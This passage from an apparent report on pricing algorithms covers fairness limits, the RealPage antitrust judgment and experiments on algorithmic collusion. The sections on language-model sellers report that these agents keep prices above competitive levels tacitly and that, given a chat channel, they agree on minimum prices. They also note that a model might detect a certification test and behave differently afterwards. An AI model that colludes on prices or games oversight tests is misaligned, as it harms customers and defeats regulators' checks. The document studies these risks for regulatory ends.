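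The softer version also has a weaker guarantee, because extra revenue from unfair prices can offset the penalty. In the song example with k at one half, each cent of price difference beyond the permitted 10 earns the company up to $1.25 per round. If the penalty γ is below $1.25 a cent, the software can do well on this measure while breaking the limit in every round. Chen and Lyu's result also requires that γ not be too large relative to the profit in a round, so the owner can't set a very large penalty and keep the same guarantee.

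### Similar prices for similar customers

Personalised pricing may put every customer in a group of one. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, give each customer a utility, a score for how much they want the product that the seller estimates from their data. Customers with similar scores must get similar prices:

|price(x) − price(y)| ≤ s × |utility(x) − utility(y)|, for any customers x and y

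A smaller s is stricter. Regret under this limit grows at least as T^(2/3), and their algorithm achieves that rate.

| Limit on prices | Growth of regret | At T = 10,000 | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | T^(1/2) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Similar prices for similar utility | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Share of an unknown price gap | T^(4/5) | 1,585 | 63,096 |

Here the seller does know the form of the demand formula. The difficulty is that when s is small enough, the best fair prices rise in a straight line with utility, so price moves in step with the customer data. Suppose an app adds 10 cents for each of a customer's past orders, and regular customers buy exactly as often as new ones. Regulars might want the product more but be put off by the higher price, or neither loyalty nor price might make any difference. The app can't tell which is true from its sales records.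 To find out, it has to charge some customers a price off the line, which loses revenue.

Not every fairness limit slows learning like this. Chen and colleagues mention work by Xu and others that achieves √T regret under two fairness limits at once. It is debatable how much Chen and colleagues' own limit protects people. It lets a ride app charge a passenger more than others because her phone is about to die and she badly wants a ride, as long as the price doesn't rise too steeply with need.

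### From simulations to real shoppers

Chen and Lyu tested their algorithm on simulated customers for up to a million selling periods. Its regret grew at about the predicted rate or slightly slower. Algorithms that charged both groups a single price did much worse when the limit allowed a large price gap, and their regret grew almost in proportion to T. Wu and colleagues also used synthetic data. Simulated customers respond to the price they are offered but never compare prices with each other.

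Chen and Lyu recall that Amazon once charged some customers over 40% more than others for the same DVDs, then apologised and refunded 6,896 people, according to a report from 2000. Instacart called its price changes small and told retailers that shoppers wouldn't know they were in an experiment, but it had to stop once shoppers found out. Before the first test, either company could have written a hard constraint into its software requiring that everyone see the same price.

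## The RealPage judgment and limits on data and algorithm design

A seller can check for itself that every customer sees the same price, but it's harder to check that its prices are competitive, because that depends on what its rivals would charge if nobody were coordinating. The US Justice Department faced this difficulty with RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords who compete with each other. In 2024 the department and several states sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing. The resulting judgment limits what data the software may use and how it may work, but doesn't limit rents.

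### How the software set rents

The case centred on two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar. According to the amended complaint, published by GovInfo, both products collected data every night from landlords' records of applications, renewals and the rents tenants paid after discounts. Listing sites show asking rents, but not the rents existing tenants agree to at renewal.

RealPage's AIRM software used rivals' private data in three stages. First, RealPage trained its models on millions of leases, and every client used the same learned parameters. Second, the software recommended a rent each night for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). It compared the building with similar ones nearby and estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each rent. Third, it set a price for each apartment and length of lease. If too many leases would end in the same month, it raised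 the price of leases ending then, so that the apartments wouldn't all become vacant at once. This adjustment could only raise rents, and it applied even if the landlord had rejected the recommendation.

Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, but the company made rejecting them tedious. A manager could accept them all at once but had to give a RealPage adviser a written business reason for each rejection. An auto-accept feature approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week by default.

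The department alleged that landlords had unlawfully shared sensitive information through RealPage and agreed to use its software to align their pricing. RealPage often told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships". The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, in which it had an 80% share according to its own documents.

Some of the most striking allegations concerned what RealPage called guardrails, rules that overrode the model's ordinary calculation.

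| Guardrail | Alleged effect | Under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Recommended rents never fell below the bottom of the range at comparable buildings, but could exceed the top | Landlords must be able to let rents go as far below the range as above it |
| Revenue protection | When demand was weak, the software aimed to let fewer apartments instead of cutting the rent | The software may not lower the target, except for rounding |
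| Sold-out mode | Once enough apartments were let, the software recommended the highest rent that competitors charged | The software may use only the building's own data |
| Governor | The software passed on increases but replaced cuts with the recent average rent | Limits on increases and decreases must be equal, and the landlord sets them |

The hard floor was a hard constraint like the battery cap, except that it kept prices up. If every landlord in an area had followed it exactly, the lowest rent there could hardly have fallen, because each building's floor came from the others' rents. The governor was also biased upward. Suppose recent rents average $2,000, and the model's best rent for tomorrow is equally likely to be $1,900 or $2,100. The governor raises the $1,900 to $2,000 but leaves the $2,100 unchanged, so the average recommendation is $2,050, although the average best rent is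 $2,000.

### What the judgment blocks and leaves open

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data at runtime, when the software calculates a price, which ends the nightly use of rivals' leases. The software can still use public data, including asking rents and whatever a landlord would tell any prospective tenant. The judgment makes two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of records, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different urban area if the first building's owner has nothing comparable. RealPage may also keep using survey data gathered by the end of September 2024.

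A larger gap concerns data that landlords enter themselves. The judgment's definition of the banned data expressly excludes anything a landlord enters about a rival, although the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that recommendations will rest solely on the owner's own private data and public data. RealPage can't pass entries about rivals on to other landlords, but it seems free to use them in pricing for the landlord who entered them. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, warns in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) that a landlord could collect competitors' future lease projections and enter them. Swapping such information may itself be illegal, but someone would have to detect it in each local market. The institute also says that RealPage is allowed to train its models on these entries, but the judgment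 forbids this.

RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Twelve months is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases run longer, so this rule keeps nearly all current rents out of the models. RealPage may use rents in only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. All clients can still share the same trained models, and RealPage can add recent public data to the old private data.

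The judgment bars the models from identifying effects in any area smaller than a state, and any new model trained on private data must treat the whole country as one area. RealPage therefore can't train a model on private leases to learn that tenants in one part of a city will tolerate larger rent increases. The department allowed state-level effects because states tend to be larger than the biggest local rental market in the case. Local conditions can still affect a recommendation through the landlord's own records and public sources such as Zillow, which publishes monthly local rents.

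The American Antitrust Institute points out that these restrictions could make the software worse at detecting weak demand. It cites evidence that, in weak markets, rents fall faster where more landlords use pricing algorithms. If so, a limit that prevents coordination may also remove some of the software's benefit to tenants.

RealPage can no longer impede landlords from overriding a recommendation, or reward anyone for accepting one. Auto-accept is still allowed if each landlord sets its own limits. These rules protect landlords who want to charge less, but they don't protect tenants when all the landlords are happy to charge more. In the institute's example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in an area. Each expects the others to have received similar advice, so each can safely raise rents by 10%. Rents rise even though nobody used private data and every landlord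 was free to refuse the recommendation.

A monitor paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that term by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the software's code. This gives it much better access than an inspector who can only compare two rents from outside. The judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it early, so the last two years or so will probably have no monitor.

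### Approval and reactions

After eight public comments, the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). In a July filing, the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as entered.

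RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no penalty. According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first tenants' lawsuits, the company said the settlement formalised changes that were "already made or planned". Its lawyer said RealPage's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* concluded that landlords could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The American Antitrust Institute wanted the department to keep watching rents in the affected markets and reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level.

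A court separately approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). RealPage's software priced about 4.8 million apartments in 2023. Divided among that many apartments, the settlements come to $75 each, or less than a dollar for each month of the period. This figure is rough because the number of apartments changed over time, but a fixed penalty of that size would deter only a very small overcharge.

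### High prices without an agreement

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, not high prices, and rents can rise together without an agreement when apartments are scarce. To enforce a ban on rents above the competitive level, a regulator would need to know that level, which depends on every seller's costs and on how customers respond to price. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation because they choose the costs and the demand.

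The standard one comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply. A customer buys from one of them or from neither, and each seller's share of customers is

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The competitive price is about $1.473. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about $1.925. With 1,000 customers a round, each seller earns $223 at the competitive price and $337 at the monopoly price.

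The monopoly price of $1.925 is hard to sustain. If one seller keeps it, the other can cut its price to about $1.66 and earn $412, a gain of $75. But if the cut brings both prices down to $1.473 in the next round, the seller that cut first earns $114 less than it did at the monopoly price, so one round of retaliation makes the cut unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a program that learned by trial and error. Each round, the program received both sellers' prices from the previous round and chose one of 15 prices. For each pair of previous prices, it kept a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible next price. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, and tried random prices less and less often. The researchers didn't tell the programs to cooperate or give them any way to communicate.

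The programs typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, or roughly $303 to $326 a round in this example. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually raised their prices back towards the old level over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep their members from breaking the agreement.

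This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed. At one price a day, it would take centuries. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but a real rival might behave differently. Sellers built on language models may not need such training at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that collusion needs no agreement than that real shops already collude this way. Such collusion would be hard for regulators to police because there would be no message or meeting to find.

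### Limits on what a program may react to

One response is to limit the algorithm's inputs, because a program that doesn't receive a rival's latest price can't directly punish a price cut. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue for regulating pricing algorithms directly, including how they respond to rivals' prices, because antitrust law doesn't reach high prices that arise without collusion.

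As with deleting sex from an insurer's data, the remaining data can still reveal what was removed. If a petrol station suddenly loses a third of its customers, the station across the road has probably cut its price, and a program that uses only its own station's sales data can react to that. Removing recent sales as well would leave the program unable to respond to ordinary changes in demand. The limit also blocks desirable reactions, since matching a rival's lower price is one of the main ways competition brings prices down. A narrower rule might let a program match price cuts but not retaliate against them, although the two are hard to tell apart when both stations change prices every few minutes.

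### Testing prices for regret

Another approach leaves the program alone and tests the prices it charged. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews this work. Here regret compares a seller's profit with that of the best single price, given what its rivals actually charged:

regret per round = (best single price's total profit − actual total profit) / number of rounds

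If both sellers in the simulation charge $1.925 throughout, each has a regret of about $75 a round, because it could have earned that much more by charging $1.66. If both charge $1.473, regret is zero. The calculation ignores retaliation by design, so a seller that keeps its price high only because it fears a price war will show regret, while one already charging its most profitable price given its rivals' prices won't.

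Low regret against a single price isn't always enough. Suppose a petrol station and its rival charge $3.00 a gallon on working days and $3.40 on holidays. Given the rival's prices, the station's daily profits would be:

| Station's price | Working day | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $100 | $110 |
| $3.20 | $40 | $150 |
| $3.40 | $20 | $130 |

Over one day of each kind, the station earns $230. No single price would have earned more than $210, so the station passes the ordinary regret test. But charging $3.20 on holidays would have added $20. Swap regret detects this because it checks, for each price the station used, whether replacing it with another every time would have earned more. Hartline explains that a rival who understands an algorithm with low ordinary regret can steer it to the rival's advantage, whereas low swap regret limits what the rival can gain.

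*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit in which the regulator estimates a version of swap regret from the seller's own records, without reading the code or proving an agreement. The regulator has to infer from those records what other prices would have earned, so the original test required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being used. A 2025 refinement by Hartline, Wang and Zhang drops that requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data.

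The test depends on knowing the seller's costs. If both sellers charge $1.925 and one claims that its product costs $1.53 when it really costs $1, its price looks like the best response to its rival's, and the seller passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge this problem and suggest that regulators limit claimed costs to a reasonable range. That might work for petrol, which has a published wholesale price, but be harder to apply to a landlord deciding what an empty apartment costs.

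Honest sellers also need time to pass. For one standard algorithm, Hartline gives the bound

expected regret per round ≤ 2h × √(ln k / n)

where h is the highest possible profit in a round, k the number of prices and n the number of rounds. With 15 prices, the bound falls to 5% of h after about 4,300 rounds. That is three days for software that reprices every minute, but nearly 12 years for software that reprices daily. And this algorithm sees what every price would have earned, which a real seller doesn't. Hartline also shows that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret in every environment unless it randomises. Random prices were what Instacart's customers objected to, though a seller could vary the price between days and still charge everyone the same on any given day.

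The audit would also have to cover every seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one seller uses a low-regret algorithm and another chooses its strategy in response, prices can approach the monopoly level without either threatening the other. Even an audit of every seller would not prevent price gouging. A town's only petrol station has no regret when it charges the most profitable price, so it would do better on the test by maximising profit more accurately.

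### State laws and petrol prices

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, whether or not the data are public. Using or distributing such a method is illegal as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage, because they don't have to allege facts that rule out independent decisions.

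New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further than the RealPage judgment. It restricts landlords from setting rents with software that collects prices or supply data from several owners, analyses them and recommends rents. The restriction applies even to public data, for which the judgment leaves a gap. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* warns companies that laws elsewhere may go well beyond the settlement. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have also moved to bar landlords from using algorithms like RealPage's.

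A 2026 lawsuit concerns Kalibrate, whose software helps petrol retailers set prices. A ban on private data would have less effect in this market, because petrol stations display their prices on signs and software can track every rival without confidential information. Those prices would count as public data under the RealPage terms. California's definition of competitor data would include them, but a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

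## Warnings and fines tested on language-model sellers

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high. A language model, which is software that is trained on large amounts of text and follows written instructions, can set plausible prices almost from the start. Its owner can also state a limit in words by adding a sentence about collusion to its instructions, called the prompt. Recent experiments compare such sentences with limits built into the payoff, such as fines. Most use Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, in which two sellers each pay $1 per unit, the competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price is $1.925.

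### How small changes of wording move prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They prompted each copy to maximise long-run profit. The copies couldn't communicate and didn't know the demand formula, but each saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the prompt didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The same happened with the newer GPT-5.2.

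The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. The profitability prompt included the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the profitability prompt, and profits there were close to the monopoly level.

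To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced a seller's notes with notes from other runs that advised avoiding a price war. The seller then charged substantially more than in the original run, so such notes helped keep prices high.

Neither prompt would worry a lawyer, and a regulator who read either one would find no agreement. An owner could unintentionally raise prices by editing a sentence in the prompt, but may still be held responsible for the result. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who told antitrust lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

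### A warning compared with hidden damages

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and tested three interventions:

- a warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and that high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties"
- expected damages, which the simulation subtracted from the profit each seller saw, without telling the sellers
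- a third seller that chose a random price between about $1.43 and $1.52 each round.

Garra ran each intervention seven times with each prompt and averaged prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds. The results use a price index:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means competitive prices and 1 means monopoly prices.

| Intervention | Profitability prompt: price | Index | Runs above competitive price | Undercutting prompt: price | Index |
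|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | $1.398 | −0.166 |
| Warning | $1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | $1.453 | −0.044 |
| Hidden damages | $1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | $1.432 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller | $1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | $1.290 | −0.571 |

With the profitability prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, and the damages removed most of it. But the final prices under these two interventions differ by only 7 cents, and Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts rather than the two interventions. The ranking of damages above the warning is tentative, as Garra acknowledges, because it rests on seven runs of one model.

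The sellers' notes would have been a poor way to predict their prices. Sellers that received the warning wrote fewer sentences about price wars than sellers facing damages (503 versus 670), but they charged more when given the profitability prompt.

Adding the random seller as a third competitor lowers the competitive price to about $1.39 and the monopoly price to about $1.56. The index in the last row is therefore on a different scale, and −0.367 means a price only about 6 cents below the competitive one. The result may also depend on the random seller ignoring the others' prices. In Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two sellers running a DeepSeek model charged 22% above the competitive price. Adding a third seller with the same model raised that excess to 36%, and it fell to 3% only with five sellers.

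### Damages that grow with the overcharge

Garra's damages follow a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington of a cartel that risks detection. In each round, the simulation works out a seller's overcharge, adds it to a running total and multiplies the total by a probability of detection:

overcharge = max(0, p − 1.473) × units sold

total = 0.9 × previous total + 0.15 × overcharge

profit shown = profit − detection probability × total

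The detection probability starts at 2%. If the price index, averaged over 25 rounds, exceeds 0.2, the probability rises by 0.8 times the excess. It also rises in any round when prices go up. Deductions can begin only after 25 rounds.

Suppose there are 1,000 customers a round and both sellers hold the monopoly price. Each overcharges by 45 cents on 365 units, or $165 a round. The running total settles at one and a half times that, about $247, and the detection probability settles at 66%. The deduction is 66% of $247, or $163. It reduces each seller's profit from $337 to $174, well below the $223 each would earn at the competitive price.

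A flat expected fine, like the one in the battery example, would not change the most profitable joint price until it exceeded the whole gain from collusion, here $114 a round. According to Garra, fixed fines alone also don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on in Harrington's model, while a higher damages multiple or chance of detection lowers it.

The damages are small near the competitive price, much like the quadratic penalty on the batteries. A seller that holds a steady price of up to about $1.56 faces only the 2% background probability of damages, so it loses on average about 3 cents for each dollar it overcharges. Two sellers that coordinated perfectly would do best at about $1.65, where each would keep $269 after a $20 deduction. The damages therefore removed the incentive to charge the monopoly price but left some incentive to collude.

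Yet the average price with the profitability prompt fell to $1.508, further than this incentive explains. The extra deduction when prices rise may be one reason, because it makes every trial of a higher price look less profitable than it would be in the long run. With so few runs, chance could be another. Some runs must have had prices well above the average or kept raising them, because deductions took 4.7% of profit in the final rounds, while a steady price of $1.508 would lose only about 0.2%.

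A real regulator would struggle to copy this formula because it requires knowing the competitive price. A court would also award damages years after the conduct, whereas these sellers saw the cost in the next round's figures.

### An instruction that raised prices

Riemer and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements for Making Market Decisions*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Told only to maximise profit, two copies charged $1.669 on average. When also told that they must "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion", they charged $1.900 on average.

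The paper measures collusion by profit, using the same formula as the price index but with profits in place of prices. Customers paid more under the instruction, yet the profit index fell from 0.442 to 0.188, which made the instruction look effective. This can happen because profit rises with price only up to the monopoly price and then falls as customers stop buying. If both sellers charged $2.35, each would earn $223, the same as at $1.473, and the profit index would be zero at either price. Riemer and colleagues point this out themselves, calling the fall in profit "a red herring".

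| Prompt or intervention | Average price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.43 | 0.442 |
| The same, with behaviour monitored | $1.619 | 0.32 | 0.278 |
| The same, with behaviour and thoughts monitored | $1.566 | 0.21 | 0.278 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.782 | 0.68 | 0.611 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.94 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 1.32 | 0.013 |
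| Maximise profit, with fines from a second model | $1.641 | 0.37 | 0.393 |

The sellers charged more when told to avoid collusion than when told to collude. The averages come from only 20 runs and are imprecise. The 95% interval is $1.72 to $2.08 for the instruction to avoid collusion and $1.60 to $1.74 for the plain profit prompt, so the two overlap slightly. With the definition of a cartel, the interval starts at $1.86, clearly above the range for the profit prompt. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the extra text made a small model reason worse.

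Results from a larger model support that explanation. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 charged $1.554 when told to maximise profit. When also told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.474, almost exactly the competitive price. Adding the cartel definition or a mention of penalties made no difference.

Another copy of the small DeepSeek model acted as a "warden" and issued the fines. The fines lowered the price by less than 3 cents, and in a market with three sellers the average price was higher with the warden than without. This is weak evidence against fines in general, because the warden had instructions to fine as little as possible and to keep the effect on profitability minimal. Its fines took about 4% of profit, while Garra's formula would take about 9% at a steady price of $1.67 and 48% at the monopoly price.

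### An instruction that pushed prices close to cost

Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction can also lower prices too far. They told some sellers running on GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Pairs of sellers with long-term profit goals charged $2.312 on average without the instruction and $1.044 with it, only 4 cents above cost and 29% below the competitive price. Each condition had five runs.

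Customers would welcome a price of $1.044, but with 1,000 of them each seller would earn about $22 a round instead of the $223 it could earn under ordinary competition. A firm that saw this would probably delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues make the related point that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction and regulators may be unable to verify it.

The same model also charged about $1.05 when told to maximise only immediate profit, with no mention of collusion. In theory, sellers with that goal should charge $1.473. GPT-5-mini seems prone to undercutting too far, and the instruction may have triggered this tendency without giving the model any information about the competitive price.

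Withholding data had a more moderate effect in the main DeepSeek experiments. When one of two sellers couldn't see the other's past prices, the average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above. This input limit holds whether or not the model understands its purpose.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when similar prompts are compared. Garra warned sellers about monitoring, and the closest prompts in Riemer and colleagues, which mentioned monitored behaviour, also lowered the average price, though by less. The large price increase came from a different sentence that gave the model a second goal alongside profit and left it to work out what tacit collusion was.

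The choice of model matters at least as much. Similar instructions raised prices with a small DeepSeek model, but lowered them to the competitive level with GPT-5.4 and almost to cost with GPT-5-mini. Models differ widely even without any instruction. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers ran Anthropic's model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Google's model captured 72%, DeepSeek's 24% and OpenAI's none. OpenAI's result came from prices that had drifted above the monopoly level, not from competition. A profit index can't distinguish such prices from ones that are too low.

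Memory and timing may explain some of the rest. Garra's sellers kept notes from round to round, while Riemer and colleagues' sellers had only the market history. Garra averaged the last 50 rounds, after prices had mostly settled, while Riemer and colleagues averaged all 300, which started with prices near the competitive level. Nobody has varied these features one at a time with the warnings in place, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

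*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) supports Garra's ranking in a different kind of market, where models chose how much to produce and the total set the price. The study ran 90 simulations under each set of rules, using pairs of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. According to Lee, external enforcement reduced collusion, but a ban stated only in the prompt did not. Riemer and colleagues note that profits stayed above the competitive level even with enforcement.

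The experiments suggest that building a limit into the payoff works better than stating it in the prompt, provided the deduction is large and grows with the overcharge. GPT-5.4 was an exception because a sentence in the prompt was enough, and more capable models may follow such sentences more reliably. But the tests of warnings and instructions kept demand fixed, and a limit that holds at one level of profit may fail at a higher one, as with the batteries.

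### What kind of limit a prompt is

An instruction in a prompt changes how likely the model is to choose each price, by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance. It is not a hard constraint in the mathematical sense, because the model can still answer with any number, whereas the constraint p ≤ 27.50 removes every higher price from the torch seller's options. It isn't a penalty term either, because it has no weight that the owner can set or an auditor can check.

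Even a deduction from profit works less predictably on a language model than on a pricing optimiser. An optimiser calculates the best price after the deduction, while a language model reads a lower profit figure and may not connect it with the price it charged. A search of the notes by Garra's sellers found no clear sign that they had recognised the damages.

Optimising for profit can also change a prompt. In Tian (2026), *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.2 set prices for two sellers in four simulated markets. A language model then studied the records and rewrote the sellers' shared prompt to raise profit. Three rounds of rewriting made collusion more stable, with steadier prices and each seller's profit closer to its monopoly level, but total profit didn't change significantly. The pattern carried over to four new markets.

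The rewritten prompts contained no instruction to collude. Their recommendations were keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor, avoiding ties, and "ratcheting" prices upward when the competitor's prices rose. Each could appear in an ordinary sales manual. Both sellers used the same prompt, which rivals in real markets would do only if they shared a supplier, as RealPage's clients did. Tian didn't test whether a warning elsewhere in the prompt would have survived the rewriting.

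Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators should test a model's pricing before a firm may use it, and should judge the model by its prices and profits instead of its prompt or written reasoning. Certification based on this test would apply to one fixed prompt, and editing the prompt would void it. They acknowledge that a model might detect the test and behave differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

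All these sellers could communicate only through prices, and the law on colluding that way is uncertain. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a simulated auction in which sellers also had an optional chat channel. The prompt told them to maximise profit and didn't mention collusion. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and agree on minimum prices. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle" (an ask is the price a seller demands). Competition law plainly forbids such an agreement between firms.

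## Unwritten fairness norms about price increases

Customers often object to prices that break no law. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) studied which price increases people object to. Interviewers telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver, read them short scenarios and asked them to rate the seller's action from "completely fair" to "very unfair". In the best-known scenario, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82% called the increase unfair.

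People were much more tolerant when the seller's costs had risen. In another scenario, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce, and 79% found it acceptable for a grocer who has to pay 30 cents more per head to charge customers 30 cents more. Three-quarters accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs, even though the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move.

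Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle they call dual entitlement. Under this principle, the buyer is entitled to the price of a reference transaction, usually the most recent one, and the seller is entitled to the profit from it. The seller may raise the price to protect that profit but not to increase it. The seller doesn't have to share cost savings with the buyer. 53% of respondents found it acceptable for a factory to keep charging $200 for a table after the cost of making it fell by $20.

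### The norm as a formula

If r is the reference price, c₀ the unit cost when the seller charged it, and c the unit cost now, the norm is

p ≤ r + max(0, c − c₀)

The batteries ordinarily cost the shop $2 and sell for $6. Their price limit stays at $6 however high demand rises, which is stricter than a 10% statutory cap that would allow $6.60. If the wholesale price rises to $3, the limit becomes $7.

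| Scenario | Formula | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Shovels rise by $5 after a storm | Breach | 82% |
| Lettuce rises by 30¢, as does its cost | Allowed | 21% |
| Rent rises to cover the landlord's costs | Allowed | 25% |
| Peanut butter already in stock rises when the wholesale price does | Breach | 79% |
| A grocer with the only Red Delicious apples in town adds 25% | Breach | 63% |
| A table's cost falls by $20 and its price stays the same | Allowed | 47% |
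| Rent rises by an extra $40 because the tenant's new job is nearby | Breach | 91% |
| A dealer sells a scarce car at $200 above list price | Breach | 71% |
| A dealer withdraws a $200 discount on a scarce car | Breach | 42% |
| A shop auctions its last popular doll before Christmas | Breach | 74% |
| The same auction, with the proceeds going to UNICEF | Breach | 21% |

The formula matches the majority in nine of the eleven cases, but some agreement is expected because Kahneman and colleagues derived the principle from these same surveys. The peanut butter case shows how easily software could get c wrong. A program that takes c from the supplier's latest price list would raise the price of every jar at once, but customers expect jars that the shop bought at the old cost to sell at the old price.

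### Later surveys

Reactions to the shovel price increase vary considerably. In Switzerland in 2008, 71% called it unfair, while a small group of Chinese students split almost evenly. In *The Price of Fairness*, Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2023) asked 65 Americans online in May 2020, and fewer than half objected. They also asked about a $3 bottle of hand sanitiser early in the pandemic. About 43% thought it unfair to raise the price to $4, and 86% thought it unfair to raise it to $10.

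Survey design may explain part of the difference from the Canadian result. Kahneman and colleagues never asked the same person contrasting questions. Each American respondent judged several prices, including $50 for a shovel, and Buccafusco and colleagues found that people tolerate a moderate increase much better after thinking about a large one. The samples also differ in country, decade and method.

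In *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (2024), Snir, Levy and colleagues surveyed 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in late 2020 about price increases of roughly 30% on goods such as face masks and chicken. Each person saw one of three explanations for each product's increase.

| Reason given | Americans who found it unacceptable | Israelis who found it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shortage | 46% | 68% |
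| Higher demand | 56% | 82% |
| None | 57% | 82% |

A supply shortage isn't the same as a higher cost, so this tests the formula only indirectly. Still, the ranking in both countries matches the Canadian one. People who heard no reason reacted as if the seller were exploiting demand, so a shop whose software passes on a real cost increase should tell customers why the price rose. Overall tolerance was much less consistent. Most Israelis rejected even the supply-driven increases, and 68% of Americans rejected such an increase for toilet paper. A formula that fits one country or product may therefore be too lenient for another.

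### Coca-Cola and Wendy's

In October 1999, Coca-Cola's chairman, Douglas Ivester, told the Brazilian magazine *Veja* about a vending machine that would raise its price automatically in hot weather. He argued that people want a cold drink more at a summer championship final, "so it is fair it should be more expensive" (*Coke's chilling concept*, The Irish Times). A Pepsi spokesman replied that such machines "exploit consumers". Coca-Cola then denied any plan to vary prices, according to *Coke left looking dumb over smart-vendor tests* in the South China Morning Post.

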